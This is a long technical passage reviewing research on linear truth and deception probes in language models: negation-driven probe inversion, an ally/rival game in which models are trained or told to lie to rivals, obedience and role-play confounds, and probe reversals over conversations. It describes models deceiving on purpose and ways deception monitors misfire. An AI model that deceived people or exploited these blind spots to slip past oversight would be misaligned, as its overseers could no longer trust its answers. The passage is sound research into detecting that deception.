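Poulis and colleagues found that probes fitted on affirmative sentences inverted on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in later layers. They also measured how much of the truth-related variance t_P and t_G each explain at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P.

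If the two directions are close to perpendicular, these shares are roughly proportional to |t_P|² and |t_G|². The gap for negated sentences should then be clearly negative at layer 7, near zero at layer 12 and positive later, which fits the observed scores. The fit is only approximate because Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression rather than a difference of means. An AUROC near 0 also requires the scores within each class to vary little compared with the gap, which the formula doesn't cover.

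Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular, and then they aligned. They saw a similar change with model size, using one dataset of statements like "Fifty-one is larger than seventty-four" and another of statements like "Fifty-one is smaller than seventy-four". True and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets in the 13B model, but in a common direction in the 70B model. In the "larger than" dataset, the labels "true" and "the first number is bigger" always agree.

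Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes on early layers mainly capture sentence polarity. That wording is a little loose, because polarity is constant in a set of purely affirmative sentences and so can't separate the true ones from the false ones. The early layers seem to contain a feature like "this city goes with this country", which Marks and Tegmark call "close association". None of these tests establishes whether that feature is association, text probability or something else that behaves the same way.

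### How many negated sentences a fit needs

Adding negated sentences to the fitting data breaks the aliasing. With equal numbers of both kinds, the t_P terms cancel in each class average and the difference-of-means direction becomes 2t_G. With a fraction q of affirmative sentences, they cancel only partly:

w = 2[t_G + (2q − 1)t_P]

If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the gap for negated sentences is now 4[|t_G|² − (2q − 1)|t_P|²]. Using the shares at layer 7 in place of the squared lengths, this is positive only if 2q − 1 is below 0.1/0.38, or about 0.26, which means q is below 0.63. More than a third of the fitting sentences would have to be negated before this probe ranked the negated averages correctly, so a few counterexamples wouldn't be enough at that layer, at least for a difference of means.

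Balanced fitting seems to help with more than negation. Bürger and colleagues fitted several classifiers on simple affirmative and negated statements, then applied them to 104 replies that LLaMA3-8B gave in role-playing scenarios, such as one where an estate agent is asked about termites. They had sorted the replies by hand into 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. A classifier built on t_G was correct on 93.8% of the replies, compared with 90.5% for a difference of means and 79% for logistic regression.

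### The ally and rival game

Negation is a property of the sentence, but Jayabahu studied the same problem in a model that has learned to deceive. The model plays a game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

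The model replies in a code that changes on every trial. On one trial, for example, L might stand for 0 and K for 1, so if the value is 1, the prescribed reply is K to an ally and L to a rival. The probe reads the activation just before the answer. If the model answered "1" or "0", the true bit, the prescribed answer and the next token would all be the same label on ally trials, and the probe might only be detecting the next token. With random letters, the prescribed answer gives almost no information about which letter will follow.

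Jayabahu trained some of the models by reinforcement learning. The original rewards were +1 for telling an ally the truth, −1 for lying to an ally, +1.5 for lying to a rival, and −2 for telling a rival the truth. With equal numbers of allies and rivals, a model that always tells the truth averages −0.5, one that always lies averages +0.25, and one that tells allies the truth and lies to rivals, as intended, averages +1.25. Other models received no such training and were only instructed to deceive rivals.

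A developer who wants a truth probe might fit it on the ally trials, where the model is honest. On those trials the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so a probe fitted to predict either one has the same examples and labels, and therefore the same weights.

On rival trials, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposites. Swapping them turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1. Jayabahu checked this at 751 combinations of model and layer and found no deviation above 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. That confirms the code works but isn't evidence about language models, since the sum follows from the labels alone. The sum also doesn't determine which AUROC will be higher.

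### What the game showed

For each model, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted only on ally trials with a "mixed" probe fitted on ally and rival trials. Both probes were fitted with the true bit as the label. The table gives each probe's AUROC for truth at the final layer on held-out rival trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted | Mixed-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, average of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
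| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with the original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed-fitted probe ranks every test trial correctly from the same activations, so they still contain the information about what is true. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that Gemma had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it.

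The mixed-fitted probe also differs from the ally-fitted probe by more than a reversed sign. Suppose the activations contained only two relevant features, the prescribed answer and whether the user is an ally. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of those two features can reproduce that pattern. A linear probe that gets the bit right for both kinds of user needs a further feature that carries the bit itself. The evidence here is incomplete because Jayabahu did not keep the mixed-fitted probes' scores on held-out ally trials. The probes do point in different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer in four reward-trained models.

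The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this view. Those ally-fitted probes had the same aliased labels as the others, yet they did not invert. The two models deceived rivals about half the time, but only because each gave every rival the same answer, which is false whenever the bit has the other value. A probe that tracked the prescribed answer would have scored near 0 on them, and one that tracked the model's actual answer would have scored near 0.5. The scores of 0.815 and 0.969 mean that these probes mostly tracked the bit.

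The negation formula may explain why. Jayabahu notes that the ally or rival role corresponds to polarity, and that the prescribed answer corresponds to the polarity-sensitive direction. A probe fitted on ally trials would then contain a truth part and an answer part. If the model reliably lies to rivals, the answer part flips on rival trials and can outweigh the truth part. If it gives every rival the same answer, the answer part may barely vary across those trials, leaving the truth part to determine the ranking. Nobody has tested this account directly, but it fits the two Llama rows, which share a base model and a task and differ only in step and batch size.

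Even the inverted probes may have learned something other than the prescribed answer. Gemma lied to rivals on every trial, so the prescribed answer was also the answer it was about to give. Separating the two would require trials on which the model fails to give the prescribed answer.

### Limits of the mixed-fitting result

The mixed-fitted probes had about 700 fitting examples and the ally-fitted probes about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare probes fitted on equal numbers of examples, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Sample size alone seems unlikely to explain a score of 0.006, because too little data should push the score towards 0.5, but it could account for part of the difference elsewhere.

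A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit. The mixed-fitted probe may be reading a copy of the prompt that the model carries forward, in which case its success is little evidence that a probe can find a fact the model has inferred. In a second version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues, under a rule that varied. The mixed-fitted probe on an instructed Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4, and this delay is evidence against simple copying.

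But the strong inversion did not carry over to this version. At layer 40, the ally-fitted probe fell only to 0.374 on Gemma and 0.285 on Qwen, and those models deceived rivals on 54.5% and 63.9% of trials. Three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to deceive only rivals about an inferred bit all failed. So the case closest to what a deception monitor would face, a model that reliably lies about something it has worked out, remains untested.

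Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of deception. The developers of a deployed monitor may lack these, both for fitting the probe and for choosing its sign.

### When two labels agree only most of the time

In the ally trials the labels agree perfectly, but many deception datasets have partial aliasing. Natarajan and colleagues, for example, use the instruction to be honest or deceptive as the label, but what a developer cares about is whether the model lied. Let d_honest and d_deceptive be the rates at which the model lies under each instruction, on questions where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. With equal numbers of both, the labels agree at a rate of

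γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the instruction and lying labels agreed at a rate of γ = ½(0.882 + 0.688) = 0.785. Gemma-2-9B never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the deceptive one, so γ was 1. For Gemma, no test on more data of the same kind could distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector.

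The more reliably a model follows instructions, the less useful this kind of data is for identifying what a probe tracks. If the labels agree on a fraction γ of trials, a researcher needs about 25/(1 − γ) trials to get 25 on which they disagree. That is 500 trials when γ is 0.95 and 2,500 when it is 0.99. Kumar needed such disagreements to show that a deception probe tracked the instruction, and had them because the models sometimes answered correctly after being told to lie.

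### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied which interpretation a probe tends to learn when aliased data permit two. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. With "Alice" in the prompt, the same models answered correctly. (Alice was the unreliable character in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, but she is reliable here.) In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 37 + 15 = 62 true. Eight base models and 12 datasets gave 96 quirky models.

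Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" are nearly the same label. To see which one a probe had learned, they scored it on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC of 1 on those questions means the probe follows the correct answer, and an AUROC of 0 means it follows Bob's answer.

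In the middle layers, probes usually followed the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a probe fitted to Bob's answers and one fitted to the truth. In a harder test, probes were fitted on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then scored an AUROC of 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

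These results count against the idea that aliasing usually produces inversion. Aliasing makes inversion possible, but whether a probe inverts depends on which features are strong at the layer where the researcher fits it. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in later layers sometimes followed the output instead. Similarly, in the ally and rival game, the ally-fitted probes that inverted at the final layer had ranked the true bit correctly at earlier layers.

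Negation shows the opposite pattern, with inversion in the early layers and recovery later. This makes sense if the competing feature for negation is a simple association, which a model can compute early, and the competing feature in the other case is the model's upcoming answer, which takes most of its layers to produce. Because the patterns differ, no rule about depth is safe for every kind of aliasing. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over chance reaches 95% of its maximum on the original data. For the affirmative city sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, that rule would select layer 4 or one close to it, where probes rank negated sentences almost perfectly backwards.

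### When a true statement counts as a lie

In some reversals, researchers disagree about which label is right. Ying and colleagues built an "expectation-inverted" dataset by placing true and false statements after a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They count the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest because the user expects falsehoods.

A probe fitted on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which suggests that it learned a mixture of "false" and "does what the prompt asks". Within the dataset, "honest" is the same label as "false", so the probe could have learned "false" instead. If it had learned only that, it would rank ordinary false statements above true ones and score close to 0. A probe that had learned only "does what the prompt asks" would presumably score about 0.5, since ordinary statements come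 with no such prompt.

The transfer in the other direction is harder to explain this way. Probes fitted on ordinary truth scored around 0.55 on the expectation-inverted data, whereas a probe that still tracked literal truth would have scored near 0. Either the prompt also changed the relevant activations, or the probe combined features that roughly cancelled out.

Ying and colleagues found a direction that predicts truth in every domain by fitting a probe on all their datasets together. But this probe has to give a high score to "true" in the ordinary datasets and to "false" after the dishonesty prompt, so it cannot be tracking literal truth. Something like "the statement is what the context calls for" would fit its labels better.

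von Klinski and colleagues choose the opposite definition. For them a statement is a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it suits the character the model is playing. If a model pretending to be dishonest states that Paris is in Australia, they would label the statement a lie, while Ying and colleagues would label it honest. One probe with one sign could score 0.9 under one definition and 0.1 under the other.

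### Testing for obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues also built a test for the obedience problem that opened this section. The model receives a simple question with a formatting instruction, for instance to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight probes from earlier work scored between 0.032 and 0.393. The only earlier probe to score above chance was the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, with its reversed sign.

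One of the eight was a truth probe fitted on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words, much as Bürger and colleagues recommend. It scored 0.070, so balancing the data for polarity did not remove the confound with obedience. The same probe scored 0.982 on a different test in which earlier examples in the prompt made false answers more probable than true ones, so a preference for probable text does not explain the low score either.

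This result fits the idea of aliasing only loosely. The statements used to fit that probe contained no instructions to obey or break, so the data had no obedience label that could agree with the intended one. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the link lies in the model itself. Training for honesty may teach a model to represent a false answer as a kind of rule-breaking. If so, even a carefully balanced set of statements would produce a direction that partly tracks obedience. However, formatting is only a stand-in for obedience in general, and other explanations remain possible.

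To remedy this, they again made the labels disagree. They fitted a new probe on affirmative statements, negated statements and questions that came with an instruction to always answer incorrectly. On those questions, the model gave more than 99% of the probability to the obedient but false answer, so the true answer was both disobedient and improbable. The probe scored 1.000 on the obedience test, which is unsurprising given how they chose its fitting data.

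The role-playing data offer a fairer test. When true and false answers were both placed after the character's prompt, the new probe scored 0.976, and a similar probe fitted without the extra questions scored 0.885. The extra questions may not explain the whole difference, because the new probe's data also included a third topic, chemical symbols.

Removing three known confounders can leave others. Another of the eight probes reads the activations when the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". On Gemma 4 31B, it was nearly perfect on the tests for obedience, probable text and agreement with a character's private beliefs. On the role-playing answers placed after the character's prompt, it scored 0.171, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified the label it tracked there.

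## The view that the model's representation has itself reversed

If aliasing is the explanation, the probe was misnamed from the start. The other possibility is that the name was correct when the researcher fitted the probe, but the model's activations have changed since. The activations for true statements would then lie where those for false statements used to, and a probe that once measured truth would rank false statements above true ones.

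The best evidence for this view is in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers scored the same questions with one probe at successive points in a conversation, and some of the scores reversed within a few turns.

### The margin score

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" correct as often as "no". They gave Gemma every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. The probe therefore scores both the right and the wrong answer, whichever Gemma would have chosen.

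They fitted a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers, using 90% of a set of generic questions, and summarised its performance on other questions with a margin. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations at the factual and the non-factual answer to a question, then

margin = Σ [s(h⁺) − s(h⁻)] = Σ w·(h⁺ − h⁻)

where the sum runs over the questions. The constant b cancels, and so does any shift that a context adds to both answers. In one of the conversations, all the answers drifted towards "non-factual", and the margin ignores this drift. If the word "Yes" adds a fixed amount to every score, that cancels too, because "Yes" is the factual answer to half of the questions.

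A negative margin means that the false answers score higher in total. The margin can be negative even when the AUROC is above 0.5, because it depends on the size of the gaps. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −6 give a margin of −2, even though the probe ranks four of the five pairs correctly. But Lampinen and colleagues also plotted the factual and non-factual answers separately, and the reversals are clear in those plots too.

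### Opposite day

The first test used a short script in which the researchers wrote the model's replies. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees, then gives two false answers, one of which puts all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica.

Before the script, the probe separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly. After the announcement the separation was much weaker, and after the two examples it had reversed. The separation reversed in the same way for a probe for ethical answers and, with more noise, for both kinds of probe on Qwen3 14B.

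Gemma's own answers changed too, with its accuracy on general facts falling from 99.0% to 11.8%. The apparent reversal could still be aliasing, because on ordinary questions "factual" and "the answer this conversation calls for" are the same label. Lampinen and colleagues raise this problem, and to address it they refitted the probe after adding opposite-day versions of the questions, labelled according to the facts, to the fitting data. A probe that tracked only the answer called for would get those examples wrong.

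### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

They then applied the refitted probe to two longer conversations. The first, from a 2024 paper, is about whether the model is conscious. In the second, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed each script as though it had. They tested the probe on generic questions and on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

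In both conversations, the margin for the topic questions started positive and ended negative, while the margin for the generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's percentage of correct answers followed a similar pattern.

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of model it is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
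| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not applicable | not applicable | 0 |

The chakras result is the cleaner of the two, because people disagree about which answers on machine consciousness are factual.

The reversal doesn't depend on who wrote the text. When Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, with the user's messages kept as close to the script as possible, the margin changed in a similar way. The reversal does seem to depend on the part the model plays. In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin moved back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

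Stories had a much weaker effect. The researchers scripted exchanges in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it more, but still far less than the conversation on the same theme did. Among the smaller versions of Gemma 3, the 12B model showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B model changed little.

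### Factual, or expected of this speaker

The refitted probe may still track the answer expected of whatever character the model is playing. Such a probe would produce the pattern seen in these conversations, where the margin reversed on the topics Gemma began to answer incorrectly but not on the general facts, which Gemma still answered correctly.

The opposite-day examples rule out the simplest version of this objection, in which the probe tracks compliance with an instruction to answer falsely. They don't rule out the possibility that the probe tracks what the speaker sincerely believes. Someone playing opposite day says false things as a game but still knows the facts, so "factual" and "what this speaker sincerely believes" are the same label there, as they are in ordinary conversation. The two labels differ only when the speaker has sincere false beliefs, as the character in the chakras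 script does, and the fitting data contained no such speaker. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the probes fitted with and without opposite-day examples reversed in much the same way on the two conversations, so although the extra examples removed one confounder, they apparently didn't remove the feature that reversed.

A stronger test would add conversations in which the model plays someone who sincerely holds false beliefs about, say, medicine, label the answers by whether they are true, and then apply the probe to chakras. If the margin still reversed, the objection would be much weaker.

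The stability of the generic facts rules out several mundane explanations. Swapped labels, a wrong sign in the code, or a probe that stops working in long conversations would have affected every question. The stability is less useful for distinguishing the truth account from the role account. Someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, so both accounts predict that the generic margin will hold.

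The stability also comes partly from the method. The researchers chose the layer by how well a probe classified held-out generic questions, including after the conversations they were studying. This favours layers where the probe still classifies generic questions correctly afterwards. This bias is less of a concern because the conditions ranked in the same order at every layer where the probe worked at all.

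One result doesn't fit the idea that the probe tracks only the expected answer. The researchers added a final exchange to the chakras script, in which the user tells the model it has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The topic margin moved substantially back towards the facts, though not above zero. But the generic margin also shrank, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly.

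### Contexts that ought to change the score

Context can justifiably change a truth score. "The children are wet" is more likely to be true given "Four children are playing in some water". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) used pairs like this to measure how far a premise moves a probe's score for a hypothesis that follows from it or contradicts it.

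On school science questions, a logistic regression probe fitted to Llama 2 7B gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50. A supporting premise raised the average to 0.78, and a contradicting one lowered it to 0.24. The probe was fitted without any premises, so the model must have combined the premise and hypothesis in a way that shows up along the probe's existing direction.

However, the same probe also responded to text that should have made no difference. Replacing the premise with random characters typically moved the score 1.04 times as far as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise moved it 0.90 times as far. Fitting the probe on examples that included premises roughly halved the figure for random characters and cut the figure for unrelated premises to 0.58. Relevant premises do move scores in the right direction on average, but a change in one statement's score after new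 text is weak evidence that the text changed whether the model represents that statement as true.

Two other findings by Schouten and colleagues suggest how a conversation could build up a reversal. They compared OLMo 7B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In its later layers, the tuned version responded more to whether a premise was labelled correct or incorrect in the prompt, as if it treated earlier assertions as true. A replayed script about chakras is full of such assertions. They also shifted the activations of premises in Llama 2 13B towards "false", which lowered the scores of hypotheses that followed from them by up to about ten percentage points. An earlier sentence's position along the direction therefore affects the positions of later ones.

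Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the change as an angle. They instructed four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, recorded the activation just before the response, and subtracted the activation for the false response from the one for the true response. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, then calculated the angle between the two difference vectors. The vectors were roughly perpendicular in the early layers. The angle became much smaller in the middle layers, then either stayed small or grew again in the later layers.

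Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector most. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did. Passages that agreed with that learned information turned it between 10 degrees less and 2.5 degrees more than random text did.

These are rotations, and a reversal would need an angle well over 90 degrees. The result also shouldn't be called a change in truth. For any one statement, the "true" response is the same one, supporting or refuting, with and without the passage. Mislabelling the statement would flip both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. The angle therefore shows how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, regardless of whether the statement is true.

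### Changed belief, role-play, or a probe out of range

If the activations really have moved to the other side of the probe, the model may now represent the false claims as true in general, or it may be representing what its current character would say. Alternatively, the context may have moved the activations outside the range where the probe's score is meaningful.

A changed belief should outlast the role and affect the model's reasoning about other things. The back-and-forth in the scripted argument is evidence against a changed belief, because beliefs don't normally reverse every time the other side speaks. The large effect of a single exchange of self-criticism is also evidence against it. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation.

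But role-play alone doesn't always change a truth probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and scored false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Prompting the model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on these scores.

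They also tried deeper interventions, including ordinary fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers and Open Character Training, which trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on reflections in the character's voice. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly across many subjects. To measure commitment, they had the model assert a false claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and separately asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

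| Llama 3.3 70B after | Rise in score of false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows use the characters' false beliefs. The last row uses other falsehoods, and its score rises because of claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them. Even so, the probe results broadly match the model's behaviour. The fine-tuned model gives the answers Darwin would give but abandons them when challenged, and the probe scores those answers much as it did before fine-tuning.

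This is hard to reconcile with the chakras result. Where the researchers took the activation doesn't seem to explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored answers in the model's turn, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn. The models and prompts also differ. In the chakras script, the model repeatedly makes claims about the topic of the test questions, while a prompt that describes Darwin leaves most of his beliefs unstated. The obvious test would be to run both protocols on one model, but nobody has done that yet.

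The third reading requires no change in belief or role, and what it describes certainly happens. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probes on plain sentences, then tested them on similar sentences in the model's chat format, with no conversation or character involved. The probe at layer 56 still had an AUROC of 0.92, but those at layers 24 to 30 fell to chance.

Lampinen and colleagues found a more extreme case with contrast-consistent search. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly with no preceding conversation. After the long conversations, many of these probes scored below chance even on the generic questions. Gemma still answered 95% of such questions correctly, so a reversal in its representation of basic facts, such as those about the vacuum of space, is not a plausible explanation.

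For the supervised probe, the margin on generic questions stays steady, so a long conversation alone doesn't take activations out of range. The margin on chakras questions is positive before the conversation, so the topic alone doesn't either, but chakras questions after a long conversation still might.

### Changed activations or a changed probe

Lampinen and colleagues used a frozen probe, so the reversal must come from the activations. Other researchers fit a new probe in every condition, and then a lower score can come from the activations, the probe or both. With d_c for the difference between the class means in condition c, the average score gap is

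frozen: w·d_c  refitted: w_c·d_c

In the frozen version only d_c can change. In the refitted version w_c changes as well.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to assess statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively. They fitted a separate probe under each instruction to predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for. The probes worked under all three, and they infer that a single boundary predicts the answer throughout and that the factual signal survives, but separate probes can't establish that. Under the deceptive instruction, only about 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on simple affirmative statements were correct, so the instructed answer was nearly always the opposite of the truth. A refitted probe could succeed by using the old truth direction with its sign reversed, or by using an unrelated direction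 that encodes the upcoming answer.

Jayabahu compared the two procedures directly in the ally and rival game. Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 15 system prompts, which ranged from a hint that revealing the value to a rival might be unwise to an order to lie on every rival request. The model's weights were the same under every prompt. Jayabahu fitted a probe on the ally trials from one reference prompt and froze it. For each of the other 14 prompts, Jayabahu fitted a new probe on that prompt's ally trials, then scored the frozen probe and the new one on the same rival trials.

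The frozen probe never inverted, with AUROCs for truth between 0.875 and 1.000. The refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which alone would make it look as though some prompts had reversed the model's representation of the bit. On one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had classified that version's held-out ally trials perfectly.

Differences in how often the model lied don't account for the spread. Two versions had deception rates of 80.3% and 80.5%, yet their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of versions with deception rates within five percentage points of each other, the refitted scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen scores differed by a median of 0.025 in the 10 pairs where both were available.

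A small change in the activations can cause a large swing of this kind. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes the true bit and the second encodes the prescribed answer, and the class means on ally trials differ by (1, p). On rival trials the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit, so the class means differ by (1, −p). A refitted difference-of-means probe has w_c = (1, p), so its gap on rival trials is 1 − p². When p rises from 0.9 to 1.1, this gap goes from 0.19 to −0.21, and the probe reverses. A probe frozen at a reference where p was 0.5 keeps w = (1, 0.5), so the same change in the activations only lowers its gap from 0.55 to 0.45.

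The activations in the real experiment differed between prompts. From layer 16 on, all 14 versions were further from the reference on rival trials than on ally trials. So the frozen scores show only that the representation didn't change enough along one direction to spoil the ranking, not that it stayed the same. Jayabahu also used just one reference prompt, and a probe frozen on another might have done worse.

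A low score from a frozen probe can also be mistaken for a reversed representation. Jayabahu fitted directions on both ally and rival trials of a game where the prompt states the bit, then applied them to a version where the model has to infer it. On a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the score for truth fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the bit was still linearly decodable, although the old direction no longer ranked it correctly. The exact gap is uncertain because Jayabahu scored the two on different subsets of trials.

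The two comparisons use probes refitted on different trials and labels. In the first, the new probes were trained only on the ally trials, with their aliased labels. In the second, they were trained on both kinds of trial, labelled with the truth. Only the second kind of refit is good evidence about whether the truth is recoverable, and even that doesn't show whether the model encodes it in the same way as before. A frozen probe can show that the activations have changed relative to a fixed direction, but not whether the information has disappeared or moved elsewhere.

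Sturgeon and colleagues encountered this limit with Open Character Training. Probes refitted on the trained models gave lower scores to modern truths that the character's era had rejected, but the frozen probe did not. The refitted probes matched the models' behaviour better, since the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The cosine similarity between the frozen and refitted probes' directions averaged 0.40, an angle of about 66 degrees, so the frozen probe was no longer well aligned with the direction that separated true from false. For emergent misalignment, the cosine similarity was about 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees.

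Neither of those is a reversal. If a representation had reversed, a frozen probe would score far below chance, a probe refitted with factual labels in the new context would score well, and the two probes' directions would have a cosine close to −1. A cosine near 0 would mean the information had moved to a different direction. Even two probes fitted on separate halves of one dataset rarely have a cosine of 1, so their cosine is needed as a baseline. To test for a reversal in the chakras conversation, one would fit a second probe on answers about both chakras and general facts, recorded after the script, and measure its angle to the first.

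## The view that there is no single direction to carry a sign

If a probe refitted after the chakras conversation were roughly perpendicular to the original, the original's sign would have no bearing on the new direction. The same may be true of different kinds of deception. If a model represents white lies, concealed insider trading and deliberately failed tests along unrelated directions, a probe fitted to one of them has no correct sign for the others. Whether it scores above or below 0.5 on them depends on how its direction happens to align with theirs.

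### From an angle to an AUROC

Suppose the activations in each class of the target dataset follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes and means that differ by δ. We apply a probe w that was fitted elsewhere. Within each class, its scores have a variance of wᵀΣw. If we draw one positive and one negative at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of w·δ and a variance of 2wᵀΣw. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

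AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The best linear probe for the target is the linear discriminant, w* = Σ⁻¹δ. This means that δ = Σw*, so w·δ = wᵀΣw*. We can now define two quantities:

c = wᵀΣw* / [√(wᵀΣw) · √(w*ᵀΣw*)]

D = √(w*ᵀΣw*)

The first is a cosine between the transferred probe and the best one, in which each direction counts in proportion to how much the activations vary along it. The second is the distance between the two target classes, in standard deviations of the best probe's score. Substituting them gives

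AUROC = Φ(c·D/√2)

With D = 2, the best probe (c = 1) scores 0.92. A transferred probe scores 0.76 if c is 0.5, 0.50 if c is 0, and 0.24 if c is −0.5.

D can't be negative, so the sign of c alone determines which side of 0.5 the score falls on. But a large D magnifies a small c, so two nearly unrelated directions can produce a score that looks like a clear reversal. For example, if the target classes are six standard deviations apart, a probe with c = −0.2 scores about 0.20, although it is only 12 degrees past perpendicular.

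### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

The ordinary cosine treats all directions in activation space alike, so it can get even the sign wrong. Take two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and activations with a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.0001 along the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, which makes the probes look like opposites. The cosine weighted by variance is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98, and the probes rank almost every pair of examples the same way. A researcher testing for a reversal after the chakras conversation should use the weighted version.

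The choice of cosine also affects the debate about whether truth has one direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes fitted on different question-answering tasks and found that most pairs had an ordinary cosine below 0.5. It concluded that truthfulness depends on the task. But those cosines correlated only moderately (0.59) with how well the probes transferred.

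Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine between probes was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with excellent transfer. A probe fitted on statements that are true by definition scored 0.99 on empirical facts, while a probe fitted on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on the definitional statements. The ordinary cosine was nearly the same in both cases. Each activation had 8,192 numbers, but the activations varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions, so probe weights can differ in thousands of dimensions without affecting the ranking.

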